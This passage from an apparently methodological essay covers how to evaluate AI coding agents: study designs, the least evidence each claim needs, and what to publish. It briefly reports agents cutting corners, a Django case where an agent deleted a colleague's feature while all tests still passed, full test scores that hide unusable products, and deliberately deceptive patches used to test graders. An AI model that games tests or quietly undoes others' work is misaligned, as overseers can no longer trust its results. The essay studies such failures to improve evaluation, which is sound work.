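A company that counted only commits or pull requests would therefore get too favourable a view of its output. Field studies, however, rarely examine any one program closely enough to identify its defects.

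### Designs that combine depth and breadth

One compromise is to draw several projects by a rule stated in advance and examine them all equally deeply. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) drew 30 tasks at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, with ten from each of three difficulty levels. A researcher could draw ten projects in a similar way and give each the same reviewers, hours, random tests and number of planted faults. If the researcher spent longer on the programs that looked suspicious, the defect counts would partly reflect where people had searched.

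Using more than one measure on each project also helps, because one measure can detect an effect that another misses. In *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026), an agent rebuilt 29 Python libraries, sometimes with extra documents describing the original design. The documents made no significant difference to the test pass rate, which was 33.7% in one condition and 35.8% in the other. But they did make the structure of the new code more like the original. Similarity rose from 0.54 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means an identical division into modules.

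Researchers can also run a benchmark and study a sample of its runs in detail. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests agents in projects that change while they work, includes a close review of 24 cases. In one from Django, a colleague added a feature that the agent first used and then deleted while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests still passed, but a separate check for the colleague's work caught the deletion. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher would need to sample runs at random from both passes and failures.

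A third option is to start with a case and give the same project to other agents. Luu's evidence came mostly from one model, which often tested its compression program on data that reads the same in both directions. If other companies' models make the same mistake, the format is probably part of the cause; otherwise, the mistake may be specific to that model. Either result would still come from only one program.

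A case study can also supply a check that a benchmark can then run on many products. Ma and colleagues found unused libraries by disabling functions and rerunning the tests. An evaluation harness could do that automatically for 50 products and measure how often agents leave a library unused. People would still have to check some of the results.

### The least evidence that each claim needs

| Claim | Least evidence |
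|---|---|
| This program has a defect. | One failure that others can reproduce, and the requirement it violates |
| An agent can build this program. | One run that passes sound tests, with a record of human help and other attempts |
| A full score can hide an unusable product. | One program, with an experiment showing that the tests don't depend on the product |
| A certain instruction makes this agent cut corners. | Repeated runs with and without the instruction, with everything else the same; several projects if the claim extends beyond one |
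| Agent A is better than agent B at these tasks. | Both agents on the same tasks with equal resources, and enough runs to rule out chance |
| This agent completes half of the requests of a certain kind. | Many requests drawn from that kind of work by a stated rule, and a check of both passes and failures |
| A fault is common in agent-built software. | Many projects and several agents, chosen before anyone knows the results, with an estimate of the faults missed |
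| Agents help companies release more software. | Records of releases from several companies, with a fair comparison group |

Collecting more evidence doesn't help if it's the wrong kind for the question. A benchmark can't show that companies release more software, even if it has a thousand tasks. A study of a thousand developers at one company has the same problem if the question is how often an agent's code contains a particular fault.

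### What to publish

Readers often can't tell which of these claims a study supports. In October 2026, Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks, judging one sound and three flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on four others because they gave too little information, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These are the most useful things to publish:

1. The kind of work that the study is meant to represent, the rule for choosing projects, and any projects dropped because they were too easy, too hard or impossible to grade.

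2. The exact versions of the model and scaffold, their settings, the dates of the runs, and the limits on time, memory and internet access. Shayanfar and colleagues, for example, give the version numbers of both scaffolds they used.

3. Every attempt, including runs that crashed, never reached the grader or had to be repeated. A case study also needs a list of what people did to help.

4. Evidence that the grader works. Nearly half the tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* come with extra patches, some correct and others lazy or deliberately deceptive, which the grader has to classify correctly. Ganhotra's proposed record of checks and removed tasks belongs here too.

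5. Results for each task, with both partial and complete success, and a margin of error that accounts for differences between projects.

6. Any part of the analysis that a language model did, with its instructions and how often people agreed with it. Ordinary software is preferable where it can do the job. Sas and colleagues used it to map each project's structure, because a language model might invent connections or give a different answer each time. They note that this fits the guidelines by Baltes and colleagues for research of this kind.

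7. The finished programs, trajectories and grader logs, as far as confidentiality allows. A benchmark can keep most of its tasks private to limit contamination and still let outsiders check its method, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* does by releasing 24 tasks with their graders and results.
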